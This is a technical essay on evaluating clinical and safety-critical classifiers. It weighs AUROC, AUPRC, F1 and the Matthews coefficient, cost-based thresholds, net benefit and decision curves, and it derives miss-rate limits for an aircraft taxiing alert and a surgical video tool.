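Many researchers distrust AUROC when events are rare. Suppose a tool catches 80% of events and wrongly flags 5% of non-events. If half of 10,000 patients have the event, it flags 4,000 correctly and 250 wrongly, so 94% of its flags are right. If only 100 have the event, it flags 80 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 14% are right. The ROC curve is the same in both cases. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC curves can mislead readers who don't realise how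 many false alarms a low false-positive rate produces when non-events are numerous.

The usual alternatives give more weight to precision, the share of flags that are correct. Recall is the share of events that the tool flags. With TP and TN for correctly classified events and non-events, FP for false alarms and FN for missed cases:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Matthews coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

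The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) argues that a high MCC guarantees that the tool catches most events, clears most non-events, and is usually right both when it flags a case and when it doesn't. A high AUROC does not guarantee high precision.

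These recommendations are still common. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline, calls F1 and the Matthews coefficient "particularly important for imbalanced datasets". *PHO-Agents*, which describes a language-model system for predicting health outcomes, repeats the warning that AUROC can overstate performance when events are rare.

AUPRC depends on prevalence as well as on the quality of a tool's scores. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three tools of different quality on data sets of 10,000 cases. They set the share of events at a half, a tenth and a hundredth, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each tool's typical AUROC stayed the same, while its AUPRC changed greatly. At one point on the same ROC curve, precision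 was 0.87 when a tenth of the cases were events and 0.39 when a hundredth were. AUPRC therefore describes a tool in one population, and a difference between two hospitals may reflect only how common the event is at each.

AUPRC also gives unequal weight to mistakes in the ranking. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show this by writing both areas in terms of false alarms:

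AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases that score above t]

Here t takes the score of each event in turn, and FPR(t) is the share of non-events that score above it. Few cases score above a high t, so the division makes false alarms at the top of the ranking count for more. Suppose a ranking of ten cases has only two events, in second and sixth place. Moving either event up one place raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75. Moving the higher-ranked event up one place raises the AUPRC from 0.42 to 0.67, but moving the other raises it only to 0.45.

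McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for tasks like drug discovery, where a company that can afford to test only a few molecules cares mainly about the top of the list. In cancer screening, missing a case is very harmful and thresholds are low, so the mistakes that matter most are among the low scores, and the rarity of cancer is no reason to prefer AUPRC.

Choosing changes by AUPRC can also be unfair to groups with lower prevalence. When McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, this method mostly improved the ranking in the higher-prevalence group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, it worsened the ranking in the lower-prevalence group. The effect was milder on four real data sets, with mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences.

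McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is better than the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim. The source that the others cited most often discusses both curves but does not claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC.

F1 and the Matthews coefficient also don't account for the relative harm of misses and false alarms. In the invented comparison, Tool A had an F1 of 0.64 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.62 at the first site, against 0.49 and 0.53 for Tool B. Both measures favour A, although B did less harm there. Chicco and Jurman's guarantee holds, but low precision lowers the Matthews coefficient even where it may be acceptable, as with sepsis alerts. They also calculate the coefficient at a threshold of 0.5, which implies that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

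If evaluators choose the threshold that maximises a measure such as F1 or the Matthews coefficient, that threshold can change with prevalence. In one set of tests in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025), the best threshold for F1 moved from about 0.55 to 0.99 as events became rarer, and the best one for the Matthews coefficient moved almost as far. In the same tests, AUROC stopped distinguishing between models when events were extremely rare.

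The critics of AUROC are right that staff need to know how many alerts will be false. The evaluator can report precision at the chosen threshold, along with the prevalence, without using precision to rank tools. Van Calster and colleagues accept this descriptive use of precision. They object to AUPRC and F1 only for tools that support medical decisions, and make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it may be unclear what would count as a non-event.

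### Why no AUROC is high enough

*Advancing Medical Decision-Making with AI*, a review of neural networks in medicine, reports that an AUROC above 0.7 counts as a sign of usefulness in clinical practice. No AUROC cut-off, even 0.99, can ensure that a tool is useful, because dividing all its probabilities by 100 can make it useless without changing its AUROC.

Less extreme errors can have the same effect. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, the true probabilities and the distorted model both had an AUROC of 0.746. At the 10% threshold, using the true probabilities gave a slightly higher net benefit than flagging everyone, but using the distorted model gave a much lower net benefit than flagging everyone. Doctors would therefore have made better decisions by ignoring the model and treating every patient as high risk.

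Even when a tool is well calibrated, its AUROC can mislead because it averages over every threshold, including those nobody would use. Richardson and colleagues simulated two tools with indistinguishable full AUROCs, although one was clearly better among the highest-scoring cases. They suggest calculating the area over only the relevant part of the curve. Van Calster and colleagues advise against this because the cut-off for an acceptable error rate isn't based on the consequences of the decision. With either measure, the hospital also has to compare the tool with what its doctors would do without it. A tool with an AUROC of 0.95 won't improve decisions if the doctors would make the same ones anyway, and a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 may be worth using if they would otherwise be guessing.

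A tool can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even when its discrimination or calibration is good after deployment. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that a group of patients will die whatever doctors do, and the doctors withhold a treatment that would have saved them. The patients die as predicted, and the AUROC may rise.

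## Measuring the cost of the tool's errors

A hospital that flags every patient with at least a 10% risk accepts up to nine false alarms for each event it catches. That is reasonable only if missing an event is about nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. An evaluator can therefore work out a threshold from the relative harm of missed events and false alarms, then use the same ratio to weight the tool's errors when measuring their total harm.

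### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a case is an event, C_FN the cost of a missed case and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If staff don't flag the case, the expected cost is p × C_FN. If they do, it is (1 − p) × C_FP. They should flag the case when

p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP

Solving for p gives the threshold:

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold t depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. If the two errors are equally bad, t is 0.50. The ratio of 20 used for Tools A and B gives a t of 0.048.

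*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) defines the costs of a miss and a false alarm as differences. The cost of a miss is how much worse it is to miss an event than to flag it, which is easy to get wrong when treatment works only partly. Suppose an untreated tumour does 100 units of harm, a treated one still does 40, and an unnecessary operation does 10. The cost of a miss is then 60, and the risk threshold for surgery is 10/(10 + 60), or 14%. An evaluator who used 100 as the cost of a miss would set the threshold at 9% and send too many people for surgery.

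The formula works only if the tool's scores are well-calibrated probabilities. Pai's taxiing alert, for example, counts the images in which the network finds a sign, and a count of six is not comparable with a probability of 0.10. For such a tool, the evaluator has to try different thresholds on data to find the one that minimizes the cost of errors.

### Net benefit and expected cost

Net benefit is the share of true positives minus a weighted share of false positives, where n is the number of cases:

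net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, the weight t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one true positive. Expected cost counts the errors directly:

expected cost = C_FN × FN/n + C_FP × FP/n

Van Calster and colleagues report both for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 benign tumours and correctly left 296 unflagged. All 894 women were going to have surgery, so the decision was between advanced and conservative surgery, and a useful model has to do better than giving every woman the same operation.

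| 894 women, one miss = nine false alarms | ADNEX at 10% | Advanced surgery for all | Conservative surgery for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 0 | 434 |
| False alarms | 164 | 460 | 0 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.428 | 0 |
| Expected cost | 0.385 | 0.515 | 4.369 |

A net benefit of 0.443 is equivalent to catching 44.3 malignant tumours per 100 women with no false alarms. The highest possible value is the prevalence of malignancy, 0.485. The net benefit of using ADNEX is 0.014 higher than that of giving every woman advanced surgery. This is equivalent to catching 1.4 more malignant tumours per 100 women, or to 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers.

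Percentages can make this gain look small or large. ADNEX's net benefit is about 3% higher than that of operating on everyone, but its expected cost is 25% lower. Both percentages describe the same 116-unit reduction in expected cost (460 − 344), so evaluators should report absolute differences and the error counts behind them. Two tools with the same expected cost can also affect patients very differently. A model with 10 misses and 254 false alarms would have the same expected cost as ADNEX, but it would send 100 more women for advanced surgery.

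The two measures are closely related. When the weights match the threshold,

net benefit = prevalence − expected cost / C_FN

where C_FP is set to 1. For ADNEX this is 0.485 − 0.385/9 = 0.443.

The 95% confidence interval for ADNEX's net benefit runs from 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for operating on everyone. This overlap is only weak evidence that the model's advantage is due to chance, because much of the interval comes from uncertainty about how many tumours are malignant, which affects both strategies in the same way. An approximate interval for the difference between the strategies, calculated from the counts, is 0.004 to 0.025, which excludes zero.

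Van Calster and colleagues object that confidence intervals for measures of clinical utility contradict the principles of decision analysis, although they acknowledge that this is debated. A doctor who has to choose today should pick the option with the higher expected benefit, however small the margin. Readers of an assurance case, however, need to know how strongly the data support the claim that the tool is better than no tool.

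### Why the cheapest threshold for ADNEX was not 10%

To calculate net benefit, the evaluator uses the threshold that the costs imply. To calculate expected cost, the evaluator usually tries every threshold and keeps the one with the lowest expected cost. For ADNEX with weights of 9 and 1, that threshold was 6%, which reduced the expected cost from 0.385 to about 0.35. Over 894 women, the reduction is equivalent to about three fewer missed cancers.

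The threshold with the lowest cost was below 10% mainly because ADNEX underestimated risk. After correction for its average error, a prediction of 10% corresponds to a risk of about 20%. Surgeons who applied a 10% threshold to the uncorrected predictions would therefore have left women with risks between 10% and about 20% unflagged, although not flagging these women cost more on average than flagging them.

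Recalibration doesn't change the order of the patients, so the lowest achievable expected cost stayed the same, but the threshold that achieved it was now 15%. At a threshold of 10%, the expected cost calculated from the published rates is about 0.371, so recalibration achieved nearly half of the possible reduction without any search for a better threshold.

With perfect calibration and unlimited data, the lowest-cost threshold would have been exactly 10%. The recalibration corrected the overall level and spread of the predictions, but it could have left errors in particular ranges. The recalibrated model also missed only about seven cancers at 10%, so chance differences in a few women's results can change which threshold has the lowest measured cost. Millard and colleagues warn that costs calculated at the best threshold are likely to be optimistic, since users may not be able to find that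 threshold in practice.

If doctors see the probabilities, recalibrating is better than lowering the threshold. A lower threshold would flag the right women, but a doctor who read "6%" on the screen would still believe the risk was 6%.

### Decision curves and cost curves

When doctors disagree about how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, net benefit has to be calculated at several thresholds. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, alongside reference lines for flagging nobody and flagging everyone. The line for flagging nobody is always at zero. The line for flagging everyone falls as the threshold rises and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. ADNEX's curve was above both lines at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range that clinicians considered reasonable.

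A cost curve plots expected cost instead, so lower is better. Its horizontal axis shows the false alarm's share of the two costs combined, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), which is the same quantity as t. Some cost curves use the cheapest threshold for each cost ratio. Another type, the Brier curve, uses the threshold that the formula gives and makes the two costs add up to 2:

Brier loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n]

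Millard and colleagues prove that this is closely related to net benefit:

net benefit = prevalence − Brier loss / (2(1 − t))

At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a Brier loss of 0.077. Dividing that by 1.8 and subtracting the result from the prevalence, 0.485, again gives a net benefit of 0.443, within rounding. At a fixed threshold, the prevalence and the divisor are the same for every tool tested on the same cases, so the tool with the highest net benefit always has the lowest Brier loss. An evaluator with one threshold can therefore use either curve to compare tools.

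The curves can rank two tools differently when averaged over several thresholds. Suppose tool X has a net benefit 0.010 higher than tool Y at a 10% threshold, but 0.012 lower at 40%. Y then has the higher average net benefit. Converted to Brier loss, X's advantage at 10% is 0.010 × 1.8 = 0.018 and Y's at 40% is 0.012 × 1.2 = 0.0144, so X has the lower average Brier loss.

A decision curve gives catching an event the same value at every threshold, while a Brier curve keeps the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm constant. Millard and colleagues find that each assumption holds only in special cases. In prostate cancer screening, for example, doctors might use a lower threshold for younger men, who have more years of life to gain from detection, and a higher one for older men, who face more complications and overtreatment. Catching a cancer is then worth more at the lower threshold,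 which violates the decision curve's assumption. The Brier curve requires the cost of a false alarm to rise by exactly as much as the cost of a miss falls, and nothing guarantees that it will. An evaluator who has to combine thresholds should state the costs for each group or treatment and add up the results.

The Brier score is the area under the Brier curve, so it averages the cost over every threshold from 0% to 100%. That includes 90%, where a false alarm would count nine times as much as a missed cancer. No surgeon would use that threshold, which is a good reason not to treat the score as a measure of harm.

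Both plots can also show how much a tool would gain from recalibration. Millard and colleagues suggest adding a curve for the highest net benefit that the tool's ranking of patients could achieve at each threshold. They simulated 10,000 cases, of which 20% were events, with scores averaging 0.6 for events and 0.4 for non-events. The scores were poorly calibrated as probabilities, and recalibration would have substantially increased net benefit at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.6. When the gap between the tool's curve and the added curve is large, developers should correct the probabilities before they look for a better model.

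### What happens when evaluators ignore costs

Few researchers weight errors by their consequences. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, searched backwards from November 2022 for medical studies that used machine learning to sort cases into two classes, stopping when they had 30 eligible papers. Only one, on acute coronary syndrome, included the costs of errors in its evaluation. The sample was small and included only free articles, and practice may have changed since 2022. Even so, given one in 30, the true share at the time is unlikely to have been much above 15%.

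To find out how much this matters, Haimerl and Reich calculated the expected risk at each threshold s:

expected risk = w_FP × N × FPR(s) + w_FN × P × FNR(s)

N and P are the numbers of non-events and events, FPR and FNR are the shares of each that the tool gets wrong, and the w's are the costs. This is the expected cost multiplied by the number of cases. Dividing by w_FP × N leaves FPR(s) + c × FNR(s), where

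c = (w_FN × P) / (w_FP × N)

They call c the risk ratio. It combines cost with prevalence, so it equals the cost of a miss relative to that of a false alarm only if events and non-events are equally common. If 10% of cases are events and a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 1.

Haimerl and Reich invented smooth curves for the two error rates instead of training a model. One setting made the imaginary tool stronger or weaker. They supposed that a developer had chosen the best threshold for a risk ratio of 1 when the true ratio was higher, and compared the resulting risk with the lowest achievable risk.

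| True risk ratio | Extra risk, strongest tool | Extra risk, weakest tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 11% |
| 4 | 30% | 51% |
| 10 | 98% | 196% |
| 16 | 158% | 355% |

With prevalence held constant, a tenfold change in the cost ratio raised the expected risk by up to 196%. The largest increase was for a tool that misclassified 27% of both events and non-events at the original threshold. At the best threshold for a ratio of 10, this tool would flag about 96% of non-events, and its expected risk would be practically the same as that of flagging everyone, so a hospital would hardly need it. The strongest tool misclassified only 4% of each group, and its expected risk rose by 98%. That increase is a better guide to what a useful tool loses when its developer ignores costs.

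The curves are artificial, so these percentages will not carry over exactly to a real tool, but the pattern is still useful. Misjudging the ratio by a factor of two added little risk, while misjudging it by a factor of ten roughly doubled or tripled the risk. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether a miss is 1 or 10 times as bad as a false alarm, but may not need to know whether it is 8 or 12 times as bad.

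Haimerl and Reich also convert the expected risk into a score from 0 to 1, which they call weighted balanced accuracy. The last steps of their published formula swap the true-positive and true-negative rates, so the extra weight for misses goes to the wrong group. The correct version is

score = 1 − (FPR + c × FNR) / (1 + c)

For ADNEX at 10%, c is 8.5 and the correct score is 0.92. The swapped version gives 0.68.

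### Tools with more than two outcomes

Many tools choose between several diagnoses, and mistaking one disease for another can be much less harmful than reporting no disease. In *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models*, Wiggerthale, Haimerl and Reich (2026) extend the method with a table that gives each possible confusion its own cost. Their example is a tool that sorts chest X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. They used five levels of severity, each ten times as costly as the one below.

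| True condition (assumed share of patients) | Called normal | Called pneumonia | Called tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (about 90%) | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Pneumonia (about 10%) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tuberculosis (about 1%) | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

Mistaking tuberculosis for pneumonia does less harm than calling it normal because the patient still gets treatment and follow-up. The harm from each error is then multiplied by how common the condition is. Missing tuberculosis is ten times as harmful as missing pneumonia, but tuberculosis is a tenth as common, so the same miss rate adds the same expected risk for both.

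Wiggerthale and colleagues tested three image-recognition networks. Two of them, ResNet18 and ResNeXt50, had almost the same accuracy (77.3% and 76.9%), but their risk-based scores of 0.853 and 0.777 imply that ResNeXt50's expected risk was about 50% higher.

They also checked how much the ranking depended on their costs. When they multiplied or divided each cost by a random factor, typically up to about 2.7, ResNet18 remained the best network in 97.5% of 1,000 trials. With typical factors of up to 4.5, it remained the best in about 90%. In a separate test, they started with equal weights and steadily increased the weight on calling a healthy patient's X-ray pneumonia, relative to missing pneumonia. ResNet18 fell from best to worst once a false alarm counted about four times as much as a missed case. The ranking was therefore less sensitive to random noise in all the costs than to a consistent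 change in one trade-off.

The example shows how to apply the method, but it is weak evidence of which network is safer for patients. The pneumonia images all came from young children at one centre in China, while the tuberculosis images came mainly from adults, so the networks may partly have learned to recognise age. The authors also assigned the severity levels from published literature, without a panel of experts.

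### Where the costs come from

Clinicians usually find it hard to quantify the harm of a missed cancer. It is easier to ask how many unnecessary advanced operations they would accept so that one woman with a malignant tumour gets the operation she needs. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 10%. Such discussions produced the range of thresholds for ADNEX, 5% to 40%.

Expert panels can also estimate the harm from errors. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, lets manufacturers sort harms into levels when precise data are missing. According to Haimerl and Reich, the accompanying guidance calls for technical, clinical and regulatory experts. The levels normally have names, such as "major" and "critical", but no numbers. Haimerl and Reich adopt the common assumption that each level is ten times as severe as the one below, to match the usual spacing of probability levels.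 Under that assumption, a panel that places a harm one level too low understates its severity by a factor of ten. Errors of that size roughly doubled or tripled the risk in their simulation. Panels should therefore check the ratios that their levels imply, for example by asking whether one missed case of tuberculosis is as bad as 1,000 healthy patients receiving unnecessary antibiotics.

The weights also have to include the chance that an error leads to harm. In Haimerl and Reich's examples of a screening test, a miss has a very high weight if the disease quickly becomes critical, a more moderate one if later tests are likely to find it, and a low one if it develops slowly. If a positive result leads to a risky biopsy, false alarms can outweigh misses. A supplier therefore can't set one ratio between the two weights for all of these uses. When manufacturers don't know the weights before release,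 Haimerl and Reich suggest that they collect data while the device is in use and refine their estimates.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. They advise against choosing the one that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because this gives the two equal weight and they are almost never equally important in medicine. They note that the right weights can vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the health system and the clinician.

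The organisation responsible for the decision should probably set the cost ratio between missed cases and false alerts, with advice from the clinicians who will act on the alerts and from patients, who are harmed by both errors. The supplier can provide evidence but shouldn't choose the ratio alone, since it could pick one that favours its product. The organisation and its advisers should write down the ratio, the reasons for it and the assumed response to an alert before anyone sees the test results.

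### When the people involved disagree

Averaging is a poor way to settle a disagreement over the threshold, because the result depends on whether the group averages the thresholds or the harm ratios they imply. The midpoint of 5% and 40% is a threshold of 22.5%, which implies that a miss is 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm. The corresponding ratios are 19 and 1.5, and their midpoint is 10.25, which implies a threshold of 9%.

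Calculating the result across the whole range of thresholds first is better, because if one option is best at every threshold, the group can choose it without agreeing on how bad each kind of error is. ADNEX did better than both reference strategies across the range, as long as each doctor used the threshold that matched their own view.

If a hospital fixed the threshold at 10% for everyone, ADNEX would miss 20 cancers and spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation, compared with giving every patient advanced surgery. The two policies are equally good when a miss is 296/20 = 14.8 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer advanced surgery for every patient to ADNEX at 10%, but should prefer ADNEX at 5% to both.

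Sometimes the preferred option changes within the range. Tools A and B broke even at the first site when a miss was 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a threshold of 15%. The evaluator can then report that B is better for anyone whose threshold is below 15% and A is better for anyone whose threshold is above it, provided the thresholds used to produce the two sets of counts stay fixed. The remaining disagreement is about values, and more test data won't resolve it. If the decision affects one patient at a time, doctors can sometimes adjust the threshold to that patient's preferences. If the hospital needs a single setting, someone with the authority to choose it should do so and record the objections.

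### Are the weights arbitrary?

Critics can object that cost weights are subjective and that test results shouldn't depend on opinion. Wiggerthale and colleagues accept that inappropriate or subjective costs can bias model rankings and lead people to underestimate risks.

Evaluating a tool by its accuracy also assumes a cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that maximising accuracy is the same as minimising the cost of errors when false positives and false negatives cost the same. In criminal sentencing, equal costs would mean that wrongly imprisoning someone is exactly as bad as wrongly releasing someone, which conflicts with most legal and ethical systems.

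Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of events and non-events that the tool classifies correctly, also builds in a weight for misses. Relative to a false alarm, it weights a miss by the number of non-events divided by the number of events, which is 19 for Tools A and B at 5% prevalence. At the first site, B therefore scores higher on balanced accuracy, by 92.5% to 83.7%, while A scores higher on ordinary accuracy, although the evaluator hasn't chosen a weight in either case. At a clinic with 20% prevalence, the weight in balanced accuracy would fall to 4, even if a missed case did as much harm as before.

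The reply is a convincing answer to anyone who wants to rank tools by accuracy because accuracy seems neutral, but it doesn't show that 9, or any other ratio, is correct. An evaluator can avoid weights by reporting only the numbers of misses and false alarms. If one tool makes fewer of both on the same cases, as A did at the second site, choosing between the tools doesn't require weights either. Otherwise, whoever picks a tool accepts some ratio, even if they don't state it.

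Fixing the ratio before the test prevents either supplier from choosing one that suits its own tool. Publishing the error counts lets readers who disagree with the ratio recalculate with their own weights. Readers can also challenge a stated ratio more easily than one implicit in an accuracy figure.

Some people will still refuse to trade a missed cancer against any number of unnecessary operations. Guaranteeing no misses would require a threshold of zero, which means operating on everyone. Usually, they want a maximum miss rate that applies even if exceeding it would prevent many false alarms. A weighted average can't enforce that limit, and it can also hide rare but severe harms, so the hospital needs a separate limit on dangerous errors.

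## Setting and checking limits on dangerous errors

A tool can have a low average cost even when most of the harm falls on one small group. At the first site in the invented comparison, Tool B missed 25 of 500 events and had a total cost of 1,450. Suppose 50 of the 500 events, and 20 of the 25 misses, were in patients with weakened immune systems. The tool then misses 40% of events in these patients and about 1% in everyone else. Its total cost and its overall miss rate of 5% stay the same, so it still meets both of the hospital group's limits at that site.

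Weighting misses more heavily wouldn't reveal the problem, because the total doesn't depend on which patients the tool misses. The evaluator has to count errors within the group and set a limit on them.

Safety engineers derive such limits from hazards by dividing the whole system's tolerable failure rate among its parts. In civil aviation, the tolerable rate is lower for failures with worse consequences. US guidance for small aircraft allows a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, about once in 1,000 flight hours.

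In a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) call for safety arguments that connect a model's accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards of the whole system.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate per image

Pai makes this connection with numbers for the system that warns pilots of No Entry signs, adapting a case study from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The assessment rates a missing warning as a minor failure because the pilot is still the main safeguard. A fault tree allows four failures in 10,000 flights from signs that the network misses. An average flight passes two signs, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or two missed warnings in 10,000 taxi operations.

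The aircraft's speed determines how many images the network gets. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking. If the network has to start detecting the sign from 85 metres away, it has about 1.2 seconds before the pilot must start reacting, and the design uses 12 images from that time.

A warning needs six detections, so the system fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If p is the chance of a miss in one image and misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of failure:

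probability of no warning = sum over i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of no warning | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1/400 |
| 0.10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1/4 |
| 0.124 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | At the limit |
| 0.20 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | About 20 times higher |

Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which leaves a margin below 0.124. The margin matters because it takes at least seven misses to miss a warning, so the chance of a missed warning rises steeply with the miss rate. Doubling the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 makes a missed warning almost 80 times as likely.

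The allowed miss rate also depends on how many detections the system needs. The network could miss the sign in about 17% of images and still meet the limit if the system needed five detections, but in only about 8% if it needed seven. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues, using a different probability distribution, chose five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%. For that combination, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice Pai's limit.

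Requiring fewer detections also makes false warnings more likely. Pai's requirements cover only misses, and Pai acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements too optimistic.

### How many images the test needs

A network that misses 10% of the test images could have a higher miss rate in use, simply because of which images the test included. Pai calculates the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of the data:

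n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger gap. Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124. The formula requires 26,393 independent samples. If the network misses 10% of them, the evaluator can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is no higher than 11.2%. If misses are independent, the chance of no warning at that rate is about half the limit.

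The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the precision. Using the full distance of 0.024 would require only about 6,600 samples but leave no margin. Pai notes that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and that other methods could require fewer samples. A normal approximation gives roughly 7,000 for the same precision of 0.012.

The samples have to be independent and representative of the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. Twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would make 26,400 images, but images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the test would contain far fewer than 26,393 independent samples.

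### When misses occur together

The binomial calculation is also valid only if misses on the 12 images are independent. If the network missed the sign either in all 12 or in none, a miss rate of 10% per image would mean no warning on 10% of approaches, which is about 2,000 times the calculated probability and 500 times the limit.

Much weaker dependence also breaks the limit. Suppose the network still misses 10% of images overall, but after each miss it has a 50% chance of missing the next image. The chance of at least seven misses in 12 images is then about 1.1%, more than 50 times the limit.

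Research on road vehicles gives good reason to expect this kind of dependence. Object-tracking software usually assumes each detection is independent of the last, but *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) calls this unrealistic when updates are frequent, because detections close together in time are highly correlated. *PEM* (2023) simulates a vehicle's sensor errors with a Markov chain, in which the chance of a detection depends on whether the previous one succeeded. It fits a separate chain for each set of external conditions that affects perception.

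Pai accepts that the images are correlated and that the independence assumption is false, but says the binomial model is only for writing the requirements. Engineers would have to verify the finished system on realistic, correlated data, and the requirements limit missed warnings per taxi operation as well as the miss rate per image. Pai also argues that random failures lie between perfect performance and consistent failure, so a system that meets the requirements will meet the safety objective even if its errors are systematic.

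The distinction between writing requirements and verifying them is sound, but it means that the safety claim has to rest on the test of whole approaches. A network that missed the sign in one image in 1,000 would have a miss rate 100 times lower than required. But if all those misses came from approaches on which it never detected the sign, the system would still fail five times as often as the limit allows.

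To show with 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than two in 10,000 whole approaches, an evaluator would need to test about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed warning. Approaches to the same sign in the same fog would not count as independent.

An evaluator can also divide the problem by operating condition. *The missing link* (2021) does this for self-driving cars. In one of its examples, a car gets an oncoming vehicle's position wrong in several successive frames, misjudges its speed and turns left in front of it. The safety case sets limits on errors in single frames and uses a formula to link them to the dangerous sequence. That formula can differ between conditions, because bad weather can make errors more likely to occur together. For the taxiing system, an evaluator could use the binomial formula in clear weather if tests support it there, and a much more cautious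 formula in fog.

### Choosing a threshold that holds a limit

When developers choose a threshold that just meets an error limit on past cases, the error rate on new cases will often exceed that limit. The error rate can also meet the limit on average but exceed it for an important group. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) addresses both problems for a tool that assists with keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder.

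Before clipping anything, the surgeon should establish the "critical view of safety", which shows that the structures about to be cut are the right ones. Mistaking the anatomy can lead to a bile duct injury. The tool analyses the 90 seconds of video before the first clip and either confirms the view or prompts the surgeon to keep checking. The dangerous error is therefore a false positive, in which the tool confirms an insufficient view.

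Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video against three criteria. A video was sufficient if a majority marked each criterion as met. Of the 700 videos used for development, 495 were insufficient, but one expert had judged the view sufficient in 135 of these. Xiang and colleagues call those 135 videos disputed.

The standard method sets the threshold to limit the average rate of false confirmations, here to 10% of insufficient videos. With 495 such videos, the tool can confirm at most 48. This method does not limit how many of those 48 are disputed.

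Xiang and colleagues' "certified" rule applies a statistical test to each group that needs protection. "Certified" refers to this test, not to approval by a regulator. For each possible threshold, the test counts the false confirmations in the group and calculates the probability of getting that few or fewer if the true rate were 10%. The threshold passes if that probability is 10% or less. With 135 disputed videos, a threshold that produces eight false confirmations passes (probability 6.9%), and one that produces nine fails (12.2%). The tool can therefore confirm at most 5.9% of the disputed videos used to set the threshold, which leaves a margin below 10% to allow for chance.

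The same threshold must also pass the test for all insufficient videos together, for six groups defined by equipment vendor or country, and for confirmations that come before the view is visible. If the test's assumptions hold, there is at least a 90% chance that all these error rates are 10% or lower. The tool uses one threshold for every video, so it doesn't require information during surgery about whether experts would disagree.

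Xiang and colleagues fixed both rules before downloading the expert ratings for 300 test videos.

| 300 test videos | Standard rule | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| All insufficient videos, falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 (10.5%) | 7 of 238 (2.9%) |
| Disputed videos, falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 (20.5%) | 2 of 39 (5.1%) |
| Sufficient videos, confirmed too early | 7 of 62 (11%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |
| Sufficient videos, confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
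| Confirmations of sufficient videos | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

The standard rule's overall error rate was close to its 10% target, but its error rate on disputed videos was about twice that. The certified rule reduced both rates but confirmed only about 10% of sufficient videos on time.

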